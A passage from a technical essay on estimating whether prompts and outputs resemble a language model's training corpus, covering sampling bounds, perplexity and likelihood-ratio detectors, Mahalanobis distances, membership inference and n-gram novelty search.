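These are absolute errors, which don't help much when the missing mass is small. If no kind occurs exactly once in the sample, the estimate is zero, though the corpus may well contain kinds that the sample lacks. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass can have a small relative error for every distribution. The missing mass can also be large even when every missing kind is rare. A 10% missing mass would be 350 million segments of the Deduplicated Pile, and it could consist of thousands of kinds, each below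 the rule of three's 0.03% bound.

The harder problem with text is defining a "kind". Good–Turing estimation only works if every segment belongs to exactly one kind. The estimate is close to 100% if segments must match word for word to be of the same kind, because nearly every segment in a deduplicated corpus is unique, and close to zero if all English text is one kind. Similarity doesn't sort texts into separate kinds either, because a post about sourdough can be close to one about yeast, which is close to one about brewing beer, while the sourdough and beer posts are not close to each other.

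Maurer's version doesn't require sorting segments into kinds. The tester picks a distance $r$ and calculates the share of sample segments that have no other sample segment within $r$. This share estimates the probability that a new corpus segment lies farther than $r$ from everything in the sample. Maurer points out that this probability is the false-alarm rate of a detector that flags anything farther than $r$ from the sample, so the calibration sample measures the same quantity.

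The calibration sample seems better for estimating the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 segments, Maurer's guarantee is that the estimate is within 7.8 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time, which is too imprecise for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 999 calibration segments in the earlier example already give a much more precise estimate of that rate. However, Maurer's bound has to cover the worst case, and his estimator may be much more accurate on real text.

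In his worst case, nearly all points lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a space with very many dimensions, and a few lie at its centre. Two random surface points are about 1.41 apart, but the centre is at distance 1 from all of them. With $r=1.2$, a modest sample of surface points has almost no other surface points within that distance, but adding one central point to the sample brings every point within it. Two samples that differ in a single point can therefore have missing masses of nearly 100% and zero. Text might behave a little like this if some bland boilerplate were moderately close to everything. Repeating the test with a second reference sample is an easy way to check for this.

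### Distances shrink as the sample grows

A prompt's nearest-neighbour distance also depends on how many segments it could be near to. In a region with $d$ dimensions, the number of sample points within distance $r$ of the prompt grows as $n\,r^d$. The nearest neighbour should be roughly where that number reaches one, so

$$r\propto n^{-1/d}$$

*Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) uses this argument for molecular simulations and notes that it holds only when neighbours are close together. It is a rough guide for a small sample of text.

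Here $d$ is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a point, not the number of coordinates in the embedding vector. For example, the surface of a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though the sheet takes up three-dimensional space.

With $d=20$, a sample 100 times larger multiplies the distance by $100^{-1/20}\approx 0.79$, which reduces it by only 21%. Halving the distance would take about a million times as much text. The 100-fold increase reduces one minus the cosine similarity by 37%, because that quantity is proportional to the squared distance.

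A threshold is therefore valid only for the sample size at which the tester set it. Suppose that with 10,000 reference segments, 1% of the corpus's own text lies farther than 0.50 from its nearest neighbour, and that with a million segments this cut-off would drop to about 0.40. A tester who kept the old cut-off with the larger sample would accept some prompts that are more isolated than 99% of corpus text. Using a cut-off from a large sample with a small one would instead produce many false alarms. The rank p-value avoids both errors if the tester measures the prompt and the calibration segments against the same reference sample.

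*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension $d$ of embeddings of 10,000 English Wikipedia texts, using the ratio between each text's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Across several models, the estimates ran from about 11 to 81, for vectors with up to 4,096 coordinates. Many of these models take an instruction along with the text, and it can change $d$ a lot. For SFR-Embedding-2, $d$ was 16 with instructions for clustering and 81 with instructions for search queries. A sample 100 times larger would cut the distance by 35% at the lowest $d$ and by 6% at the highest.

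*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) studies a much smaller region, the neighbourhood of a single text. Its experiments used language models to write variations of medical texts from PubMed, then estimated how many dimensions were needed to reproduce the differences between the variations' embeddings, which had 768 coordinates. For Llama-3.2-1B, the estimate was between 4 and 32 dimensions, depending on how much randomness the sampling allowed.

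Averaging such figures would be a mistake because, according to *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), estimates are sensitive to the choice of embedding and different estimators aren't directly comparable. A tester can measure the relevant dimension $d$ directly, using the definition in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by computing the average nearest-neighbour distance for several sample sizes and plotting it against sample size on logarithmic axes, where the slope is $-1/d$.

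Extending that line to the whole corpus is risky. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues embedded about 190 million educational web pages in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) and measured nearest-neighbour similarity in random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million. In the smaller subsets, the gap between neighbours shrank with sample size roughly as the power law predicts. Above about 10 million pages, it shrank much faster. In a corpus of machine-written text, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size.

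Their explanation is that large collections contain many texts with the same meaning, but small samples rarely include two of them. In their model, the probability that a document in a sample of $N$ documents has the same meaning as another in the sample is about $1-e^{-(N-1)/K}$, where $K$ is the effective number of distinct meanings. If $K$ were 100 million, that probability would be 0.01% in a sample of 10,000, 10% in a sample of 10 million and 63% in a sample of 100 million. So a tester who extrapolates from small samples will underestimate how many near-copies the corpus contains.

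### When similar texts come in clumps

Texts on the same subject tend to be grouped together. A chess manual has hundreds of segments about chess, and a cookery site has thousands of recipes. This grouping doesn't affect the miss formula if the tester draws individual segments at random, because each segment is equally likely to be drawn wherever it is, but it matters a great deal if the tester draws whole documents, or whole files of a web crawl, to save time.

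Suppose 300 segments similar to the prompt are spread over three manuals. A 1% sample of segments misses all of them 5% of the time, but a 1% sample of documents misses all three manuals $0.99^3\approx97\%$ of the time. When documents are sampled, $k$ is effectively the number of documents that contain a similar segment.

The rule of three gives a weaker bound in the same way. Suppose a sample has 10,000 segments, 50 from each of 200 documents. If the similar text fills whole documents, the tester has made only 200 independent draws, and the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 0.03%. If the similar text is scattered thinly over many documents, the bound is closer to 0.03%. The tester usually doesn't know which is the case, so the safe choice is to count documents, or to count files if the sample consists of whole files that each come from one website.

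Good–Turing's error is more misleading because it makes the estimate of the missing mass too low. If the only chess manual in the sample contributes 50 segments, chess no longer counts as a kind that occurs once, although the tester came across it in only one document. Few kinds will then occur exactly once, which lowers the estimate. Keeping one random segment per document removes the problem, but the estimate is then about documents and gives a long novel no more weight than a short post.

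### A match settles more than its absence

The claim "nothing like this was in the training data" covers the whole corpus, so it is false if a random sample of any size contains even one segment that poses the same problem as the prompt. Someone has to read both texts to confirm the match, because a close neighbour in embedding space may share only the topic, as the deodorant sentences did.

One match in the sample also suggests that the corpus contains more. If the Deduplicated Pile held only one segment similar to a given prompt, a random sample of 10,000 segments would include it about once in 350,000 attempts. After one match, the 95% interval for the number of similar segments in the corpus runs from roughly 9,000 to 2 million.

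Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence. If the corpus contains nothing similar, the sample will show no match. If it contains $k$ similar segments, the sample shows no match with probability $e^{-fk}$. An empty result therefore favours "nothing similar" over "$k$ similar segments" by a factor of $e^{fk}$. For a 1% sample, that factor is 1.01 against a single similar segment, 2.7 against 100 and over 20,000 against 1,000. An empty 1% sample thus all but rules out that such text is common in the corpus, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the corpus contains one copy.

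If a random sample contains no text like the prompt, a tester can conclude that such text makes up less than a stated share of the corpus, under a stated definition of "like". A small sample can't show that the model never saw anything like the prompt.

### When to search the whole corpus

If a few similar texts would change the conclusion, sampling is the wrong method. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten similar segments, the tester has to sample 26% of the corpus. To have the same chance of catching a single segment, the tester has to sample 95% of the corpus, which is almost as much work as searching all of it.

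A random sample is likely to miss the text needed to answer most questions about membership, such as whether a benchmark question leaked into training. The same is true of questions about density that depend on the text closest to the prompt. Kirchenbauer and colleagues searched all 3.5 billion segments for each query's 1,000 nearest neighbours and used 10,000 random segments only to represent the rest. The random segments had about a 0.3% chance of including even one of the 1,000 nearest, so they could not have replaced the search.

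The amount of computing a full search needs depends on the training stage. Fine-tuning corpora are often small enough to search in full. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 and used the 1% sample only for pretraining. Embedding their 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100s, graphics processors commonly used in AI. Where a full pretraining search would take too much computing, a tester can use the random sample to find which sources contain anything related to the prompt, then search those sources completely. This will miss a relevant text in an unexpected place, like the sourdough question in a code repository.

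Searching the whole corpus removes the sampling error but not the embedding's errors. If the corpus contained a gardening text that avoids the letter "e", a search by topic for the baker's request would still rank it far below ordinary posts about sourdough.

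## Can the model's own probabilities or features replace the sample?

Sampling and searching both require access to the corpus, which many developers keep secret. The model is often easier to get, and it was trained on the whole corpus. It assigns a probability to any prompt, and in doing so computes vectors, called *features*, that can serve as an embedding. If prompts from outside the training data reliably got low probabilities or unusual features, a tester wouldn't need a sample.

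### Probable is not the same as typical

The simplest substitute is to flag prompts on which the model has high perplexity. This catches random keystrokes but misses prompts that lie outside the training data because they are too predictable. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet 100 flips will almost always include some tails.

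Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. We can measure how improbable a sequence is in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability. For 100 heads, and for any one sequence with ten tails, this gives

$$-100\log_2 0.9\approx 15\text{ bits},\qquad -90\log_2 0.9-10\log_2 0.1\approx 47\text{ bits}$$

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, all heads is the most probable sequence of 100 flips, about 3.5 billion times as probable as any one sequence with ten tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails and only one with none. A typical sequence therefore has about ten tails, and 94% of sequences drawn have between 5 and 15, which corresponds to 31 to 63 bits of surprisal. All heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts.

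A sequence is *typical* of a source if its probability is close to that of the source's usual output. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, 100 heads in a row isn't typical, and anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Yet a tester who flags only high perplexity would accept it, because its perplexity is 1.11, compared with 1.38 for a sequence with ten tails. The same tester would accept a page that repeats one word a thousand times. After the first few lines, a language model will usually predict the next repetition with near certainty, so the page's perplexity is low even though hardly any document looks like that.

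The tester could flag perplexities that are unusually low as well as those that are unusually high, but would need a calibration sample from the corpus to know which perplexities are usual. This test would still miss some anomalies. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, ninety heads followed by ten tails has a typical probability, about 47 bits, but nobody would believe that the sequence came from ordinary flips. To catch it, the tester would have to check another property, such as the longest run of tails. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, note that different notions of typicality can lead to very different verdicts and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

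### When foreign data get the higher probability

Experiments on this subject mostly report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD items that a score flags against the share of in-distribution items it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD item gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen in-distribution item, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank in-distribution items above OOD items.

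In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported such a reversal in models that assign probabilities to images. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, and models trained on pictures of clothing did the same for handwritten digits. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, found an extreme case in text. They used newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data and sentences from film reviews as the OOD data. The probability under a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, which means that the film sentence was more probable than the newsgroup post in more than 99% of pairs.

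Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length. The posts are much longer, and each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. When they used a different set of film reviews, IMDB, as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.755. Perplexity is normalized for length, so the 0.008 result is evidence against using the probability of a whole text, not against using perplexity.

Perplexity can also fail as an OOD score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarization model, on BBC news articles, then used the perplexity of its summaries to detect articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The AUROC was 0.424, so its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles tended to have slightly lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. In a second experiment, they trained a model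 to translate English into French and used perplexity to detect sentences from nine other collections. The AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657.

These perplexities are computed from $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the summary given the article, not from $p(x)$, and an unfamiliar article can lead to a predictable summary. Ren and colleagues often saw PEGASUS summarise CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that may well have a low perplexity. The result is therefore a reason not to judge a prompt by the model's confidence in its answer, but it doesn't show how well the perplexity of the prompt itself would have worked.

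### Dividing by a second probability

A text can be improbable because it is long or uses rare words, even if it comes from the training distribution. Comparing two probabilities for the same text removes much of this effect. If a tester knew the probability $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ of a text under the foreign source, as well as its probability $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ under the training distribution, the best score would be the *likelihood ratio*

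$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no score catches more foreign texts than the likelihood ratio does at the same false-alarm rate. The factor $4^{s-r}$ for the bracket prompts was such a ratio, and we could calculate it because the experimenters had chosen both sources.

For real prompts, nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$, so the tester has to choose a stand-in. As Zhang and colleagues explain, using the plain probability assumes that $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same for every string, as if all text from outside the training data were typed at random. This is usually a poor assumption, because most foreign prompts are also written in a human language.

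In 2019, a team led by Jie Ren proposed using a *background model* as the stand-in and tested it on bacterial genomes. This model captures general statistics, such as how common each letter is. If a stretch of DNA is probable only because it contains common letters, both models give it a high probability, and the effect cancels when the two are compared.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to language models by dividing a text's probability under a pretrained model by its probability under the fine-tuned version. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts. If this makes a new contract ten times as probable and a recipe a tenth as probable, the ratio is 0.1 for the contract and 10 for the recipe. On the newsgroup posts and film sentences, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000. Length could have helped, since the gains from fine-tuning add up over a long post, but the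 ratio also scored 1.000 against the IMDB reviews, where the length difference had hurt the plain probability's score much less.

The results were worse when the foreign texts were more similar to the familiar ones. CLINC150 is a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, including some outside the range of requests it handles. On this collection, the ratio scored 0.917, compared with 0.821 for the probability alone.

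How well the ratio detects spam depends heavily on the stand-in. On text messages, the ratio scored 0.866, worse than the plain probability's 0.960. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters, so their messages don't resemble the natural language that the pretrained model represents. Random typing may be a better stand-in for such messages. On emails from the company Enron, the ratio scored 0.991 and the plain probability 0.721. Fine-tuning the stand-in on actual spam messages raised the ratio's score on the text messages to 1.000, but this requires examples of the spam to be detected.

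The ratio also performed poorly on short prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested it with MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, by using it to separate general yes/no questions from mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.130, which means the ratio usually ranked the general questions as more in-distribution than the mathematics problems. Adding the model's answer to the question raised the AUROC to 0.636. A one-line question may contain too few tokens for a reliable comparison.

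Even where the ratio works, it only tests whether a text is foreign to the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model serves as the model of the foreign source, so a high ratio means that a text looks more like general text than like the fine-tuning data. The sourdough question would get a high ratio from the law firm's model even if the pretraining corpus contained thousands of such questions. To test in the same way whether a prompt is foreign to the pretraining corpus, the tester would need a model of the text that the corpus lacks.

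### Perplexity mixes the training stages

A fine-tuned model's perplexity on its own has the opposite problem, because it reflects both pretraining and fine-tuning. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text*, point out that a text from outside the fine-tuning data may have been in the pretraining corpus, in which case the model will still predict it well. They compared a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a model trained from scratch on the same in-distribution texts. With perplexity as the score, the model trained from scratch had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, which covered three smaller datasets and six topics of newsgroup posts. On the politics posts, its AUROC was 0.875, against 0.754 for the fine-tuned model.

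A model trained from scratch on only a few thousand texts may represent them poorly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a fresh model on the in-distribution texts alone, but also taught it to imitate the fine-tuned model's predictions and internal vectors. This raised the AUROC on the politics posts a little further, to 0.885.

A tester with a random sample of a pretraining corpus could use the simpler version and train a small model on the sample alone. Although that model's perplexity would depend on one known body of text, unlike a finished chatbot's, the tester would still need the sample.

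### Measuring distance in the model's features

Features seem more promising than probabilities, because they can record what a text is about as well as how predictable it is. Ren and colleagues took the vectors that PEGASUS computes for the tokens of an article and averaged them to get an input embedding. They averaged the vectors for the summary in the same way to get an output embedding. To decide how unusual an embedding $z$ is, they used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which depends on the mean $\mu$ of the training embeddings and on their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together:

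$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The formula gives a squared distance in units of the data's spread. Suppose the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 3 from east to west and 1 from north to south, with no correlation between the two. A text 3 units east of the mean gets $3^2/3^2=1$, which is ordinary. A text 3 units north gets $3^2/1^2=9$, though it is just as far from the mean on the map.

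This is also a probability calculation. If the training embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, then $\mathrm{MD}(z)/2$ is the negative logarithm of the density at $z$, plus a constant. The distance therefore has the same weakness as a plain probability, and the same repair is available. The *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general text:

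$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\mathrm{MD}(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between two Gaussians, up to a constant and a factor of two. Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 of the BBC articles and the other to 10,000 pages from C4, a public collection of English web text. For outputs, they fitted the first Gaussian to the human-written summaries in the training data and the second to the model's summaries of the web pages.

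The table gives the AUROC for telling each collection apart from BBC articles:

| Collection | Perplexity of summary | Distance of article | Relative distance of article | Relative distance of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
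| Forum conversations | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The features did much better than perplexity, and subtracting the background helped most with news from other publishers, which is hardest to tell apart from BBC news. But the method still needed a sample of 10,000 training articles, which it compressed into a mean and a covariance matrix that are quick to use once fitted. As with the fine-tuned ratio, a high score means only that a text looks less like BBC news than like general web text.

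The method failed on one collection in the translation experiment, a set of legal texts. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 0.389 there, which means the legal sentences tended to score as closer to the training data than the in-distribution test sentences. Ren and colleagues counted words and found that the legal texts shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did, which they suggest may explain the low scores. If so, the distance may have measured density correctly, and the label "OOD" may have been wrong because it was based on the name of the collection.

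### When the training data form several clusters

A single Gaussian has only one centre, but the embeddings of a corpus of news, code and recipes are likely to form several clusters. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, half of them around −5 and half around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is $5^2+1^2=26$. A prompt at 0 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, although almost no training text is near it. A training text at +5 has a squared distance of $25/26\approx0.96$, so the method would rank it as more foreign than the prompt. The distance to the nearest neighbour would rank them correctly, because it would be large for the prompt and small for the training text.

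Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, plotted the features of translation models and found several clusters of this kind. They argue that such clusters reveal a basic flaw in using the Mahalanobis distance for text generation. With a classifier, a tester can fit one centre per labelled class, but a translation model's training data have no such classes.

In experiments by Darrin and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance detected some types of unfamiliar text better than others. Its average AUROC was 0.92 when translation models received sentences in the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. It was 0.78 when the language was right but the subject was unfamiliar, such as medicine, and 0.84 for unfamiliar kinds of dialogue. The researchers also proposed a score that needs neither features nor training data. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the whole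 vocabulary are from being equal at each step, then averages the result over the output. This score had a higher average AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance on languages (0.95) and subjects (0.85), but a lower one on dialogues (0.79).

Using more centres does not always solve the problem. Uppaal and colleagues gave each known class its own centre in RoBERTa's features. The Mahalanobis distance then separated newsgroup posts from seven other datasets almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.990 and 1.000. On a news dataset that they had split by topic, it scored only 0.550, while the distance to a near neighbour scored 0.816 with the same features. The earlier result, in which 84.5% of texts on unseen topics passed the cut-off, also came from a near-neighbour distance. A test can therefore have an AUROC above 0.8 and still miss most foreign texts, because the AUROC averages over all cut-offs,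 including many that would raise too many false alarms.

Larger and more general models may be harder to test. Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model not specifically trained on German, to translate sentences into English, and tried to pick out the German ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66. Methods that used only the output probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.59. The best method, which compared the output probabilities with those for a set of familiar sentences, scored 0.71. The features of a broad model may not separate familiar from foreign text as well, or plenty of German may have slipped into the pretraining corpus, for example as quotations on web pages in other languages. A random sample of the corpus would help to decide between these explanations, which the features alone can't do.

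### Does an unusual feature mean another distribution?

Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of distance. They studied models trained to sort images into classes. Testers use these models' features to check whether an image lies far from the training images, or their probabilities to check whether the model is unsure of the class. Both questions differ from whether the image came from another distribution, so better scoring can't fix the mismatch.

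In their clearest example, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

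Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to find out how much of the error comes from missing features. They used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to compute features for ImageNet pictures and foreign pictures. They then trained a linear classifier on examples of both, which an ordinary tester couldn't do without knowing the foreign source. On the hardest foreign set, the oracle's error was still over 5% with the largest network, which had also been trained on a huge number of internet images. They call this error irreducible because no distance can recover information that the features lack. However, the oracle only shows what a straight boundary can achieve, and a curved one might separate a few more pictures.

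The ordinary methods did considerably worse than the oracle, because the features also contain a lot of irrelevant information. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the foreign pictures. The directions that worked best for one foreign set also made the method worse at detecting others, so no single choice is best for everything a tester might want to detect.

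Li and colleagues extend the argument to models that estimate $p(x)$ directly, which includes language models. Suppose the familiar data follow a bell curve around 0 and the foreign data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives low density to points far from 0 on either side, and its density has an AUROC of about 0.86 as an OOD score. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, so it ranks points by how far right they are. Its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible for these two curves. If the foreign data were centred at −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 0.08. A better model of the training data is therefore not always a better detector, and the best detector depends on the foreign source.

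### How much of this applies to text?

The result with the dogs probably doesn't transfer directly. A network that sorts pictures into three classes can discard nearly everything that doesn't help tell those classes apart, whereas a language model has to predict every next token, and texts about dogs continue differently from texts about cats. Earlier results from Uppaal and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Training RoBERTa to classify newsgroup posts made other datasets harder to detect, but the same kind of training made unseen news topics easier to detect, so it can also bring out useful distinctions.

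For their one text result, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and more than 92% of the QNLI pairs. SNLI poses the same task as the training data, so the model may have been confident because it could do the task. QNLI is a better example of misplaced confidence because it pairs questions with sentences.

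Irrelevant features could be a bigger problem for text than missing ones. A language model's features must carry some information about spelling, since it can spell, but that is little help with the baker's request to avoid the letter "e" if topic accounts for most of the distance. The argument about $p(x)$ applies to text without any change. It follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a prompt is foreign:

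$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{in}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{in})}\times\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{in})}$$

A perfect model of the training distribution would supply only $p(x\mid\text{in})$. The other quantities depend on where else prompts come from, and how often.

The same objection applies to a test against a random corpus sample, because the nearest-neighbour distance is also a distance between features. But Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection, which looks for items in thinly populated regions, whether or not they came from elsewhere. A tester can therefore avoid the objection by reporting only that a prompt lies in a thinly populated region. As the programmer's joke about sourdough showed, an isolated prompt need not have come from another distribution.

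Li and colleagues want new methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, such a method needs an assumption about that other distribution. A tester can sometimes make one, for example when the question is whether prompts resemble BBC news or the general web. Examples of both are available, so a classifier can learn the difference. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on the article embeddings, and it separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.828 for the relative distance.

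Such a classifier can miss foreign texts that don't resemble the foreign examples it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but not hamsters, which are more like porcupines. A tester who doesn't know what the foreign prompts might look like can't ensure that the training examples resemble them, so the classifier may miss those prompts too.

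### Substitutes for a closed corpus

Nearly all of these methods still need some training text, if only to set a cut-off. When the developer hasn't released any, a tester can use a public corpus, text generated by the model, or *membership inference*, which means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data.

A public corpus such as C4 is the easiest to use. If thousands of C4 pages resemble a prompt, a closed corpus built from the web very likely contains similar pages, unless the developer filtered them out. Finding no similar pages in C4 is much weaker evidence that the closed corpus lacks them. If the developer bought a large archive of annotated chess games, a chess question could look isolated in C4 while being close to millions of segments that the model trained on. A prompt that looks isolated in C4 is therefore best described as "rare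 on the public web". The p-value also loses its guarantee, because the calibration segments no longer come from the model's training corpus.

Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining) makes the substitution worse. Developers often collect fine-tuning conversations privately, and C4 contains little that resembles them. Public sets of instructions and replies, like those used for the T3 filter, may be closer in form, but their subjects or proportions may not match. Text a model wrote during reinforcement learning is even less likely to have a public counterpart.

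A tester could instead generate the reference sample with the model itself. A model that has only been pretrained, when given an empty prompt and sampled from its unadjusted probabilities, produces text from its estimate of the training distribution. Enough samples would show roughly which kinds of text were common in pretraining. They would represent rare kinds less reliably because the model had few examples to learn from, and the common practice of favouring high-probability tokens would make those kinds even rarer in the sample.

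The more serious problem is circularity. A model that generalises can write kinds of text that its corpus lacked. If one of its samples resembles the prompt, the tester can't tell whether the corpus contained similar text or the model generalised, which is what the test was meant to find out. Post-training moves the samples further from the pretraining corpus. A chatbot mostly writes replies in the style its developer rewarded, so its samples could be mostly polite explanations even if it learned the facts from rude forum posts.

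Membership inference avoids the need for a reference sample of similar texts, but it addresses only membership. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, designed a method that uses a public corpus in a more modest role. It starts from the observation that a model may give a text high probability just because the text consists of common words. For each token, the method therefore combines the model's probability with the token's frequency in about 15 gigabytes of C4, or of Chinese web text for Chinese models. The score is

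$$\alpha_i=-p_{\text{model}}(x_i)\,\log p_{\text{public}}(x_i)$$

where $p_{\text{model}}(x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives the token in its context. The score is high when the model confidently predicts a word that is generally rare, which is a sign that it may have seen the passage. The method caps each token's score so that a few words can't dominate, then averages over the first occurrence of each token, because later occurrences are easier to predict. The public corpus only has to supply word frequencies, which are likely to be similar in any large web corpus. A nearest-neighbour test would require it to contain the right passages.

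The AUROCs ranged from 0.677 to 0.766 across seven models. On excerpts from books, the AUROC for GPT-3 was 0.725, and at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method caught 33.6% of the excerpts that counted as training data. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 excerpts, of which 100 were in the corpus. At those rates, the method would flag about 34 of the 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 6% of the flagged excerpts would have been in the corpus.

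Even these figures may be too favourable. The corpora are closed, so the experimenters had to use dates to infer which texts were members. In the Chinese benchmark, for instance, they counted patents published before 2023 as members and patents with a priority date after 1 March 2024 as non-members. A method could do well partly by detecting changes in subject or vocabulary between the two periods. Some of the older patents may also never have been in the corpus.

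A low score is little evidence that a text is unfamiliar. The method misses most members at a strict cut-off, and even a true non-member can lie in a dense region of the training data. Post-training makes the score even harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on courteous replies can raise the probability of a courteous reply the model never saw and lower the probability of a passage from a pretraining document. Many services also withhold the token probabilities needed to compute the score.

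## How can a model's outputs be tested?

Outputs need to be tested separately from prompts, because a model can write something new in response to an ordinary prompt or copy training text in response to a strange one. Comparing an output with a random sample of the corpus, using the same method as for prompts, would show whether it lies in a region with few training texts. But if the output is a copy of a single text, a small sample will almost certainly miss that text.

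Testing outputs therefore means searching the whole corpus. The tests must also account for nonsense, because a page of random letters is new by almost any measure but is no evidence that the model generalised.

### Exact matches

The simplest tests look for word-for-word copies. An *n-gram* is a sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens, and the *n-gram novelty* of an output is the share of its n-grams that don't occur in the corpus. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy et al., 2023) introduced this measure, and *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Smith and Elazar, 2024) developed it further. The second paper gives an example in which the corpus contains only the words "hello" and "world", the output is "lloyd", and each letter is a token. Of the output's five letters, only "y" is missing from the corpus, so the 1-gram novelty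 is 1/5. The novelty is 2/4 for 2-grams, 2/3 for 3-grams and 2/2 for 4-grams.

The result depends heavily on $n$. Nearly every text looks copied if $n$ is 2, because the corpus contains most common word pairs, and nearly every text looks new if $n$ is 50. Researchers therefore plot novelty for a range of lengths. To avoid choosing $n$, Merrill and colleagues also proposed finding, for each token, the length of the longest sequence that ends there and occurs in the corpus. For "lloyd", the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1.4 and a maximum of 3. The maximum is better for finding one copied passage in a long output, because a single passage has little effect on the mean.

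An index called a *suffix array* makes such lookups fast even in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Suppose the corpus is "the dog saw the cat". The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there:

- cat
- dog saw the cat
- saw the cat
- the cat
- the dog saw the cat

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list, much as people look up a word in a dictionary. For 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 halvings. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine built this way. The engine's index takes 7 bytes per token, and the engine counts a phrase's occurrences in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

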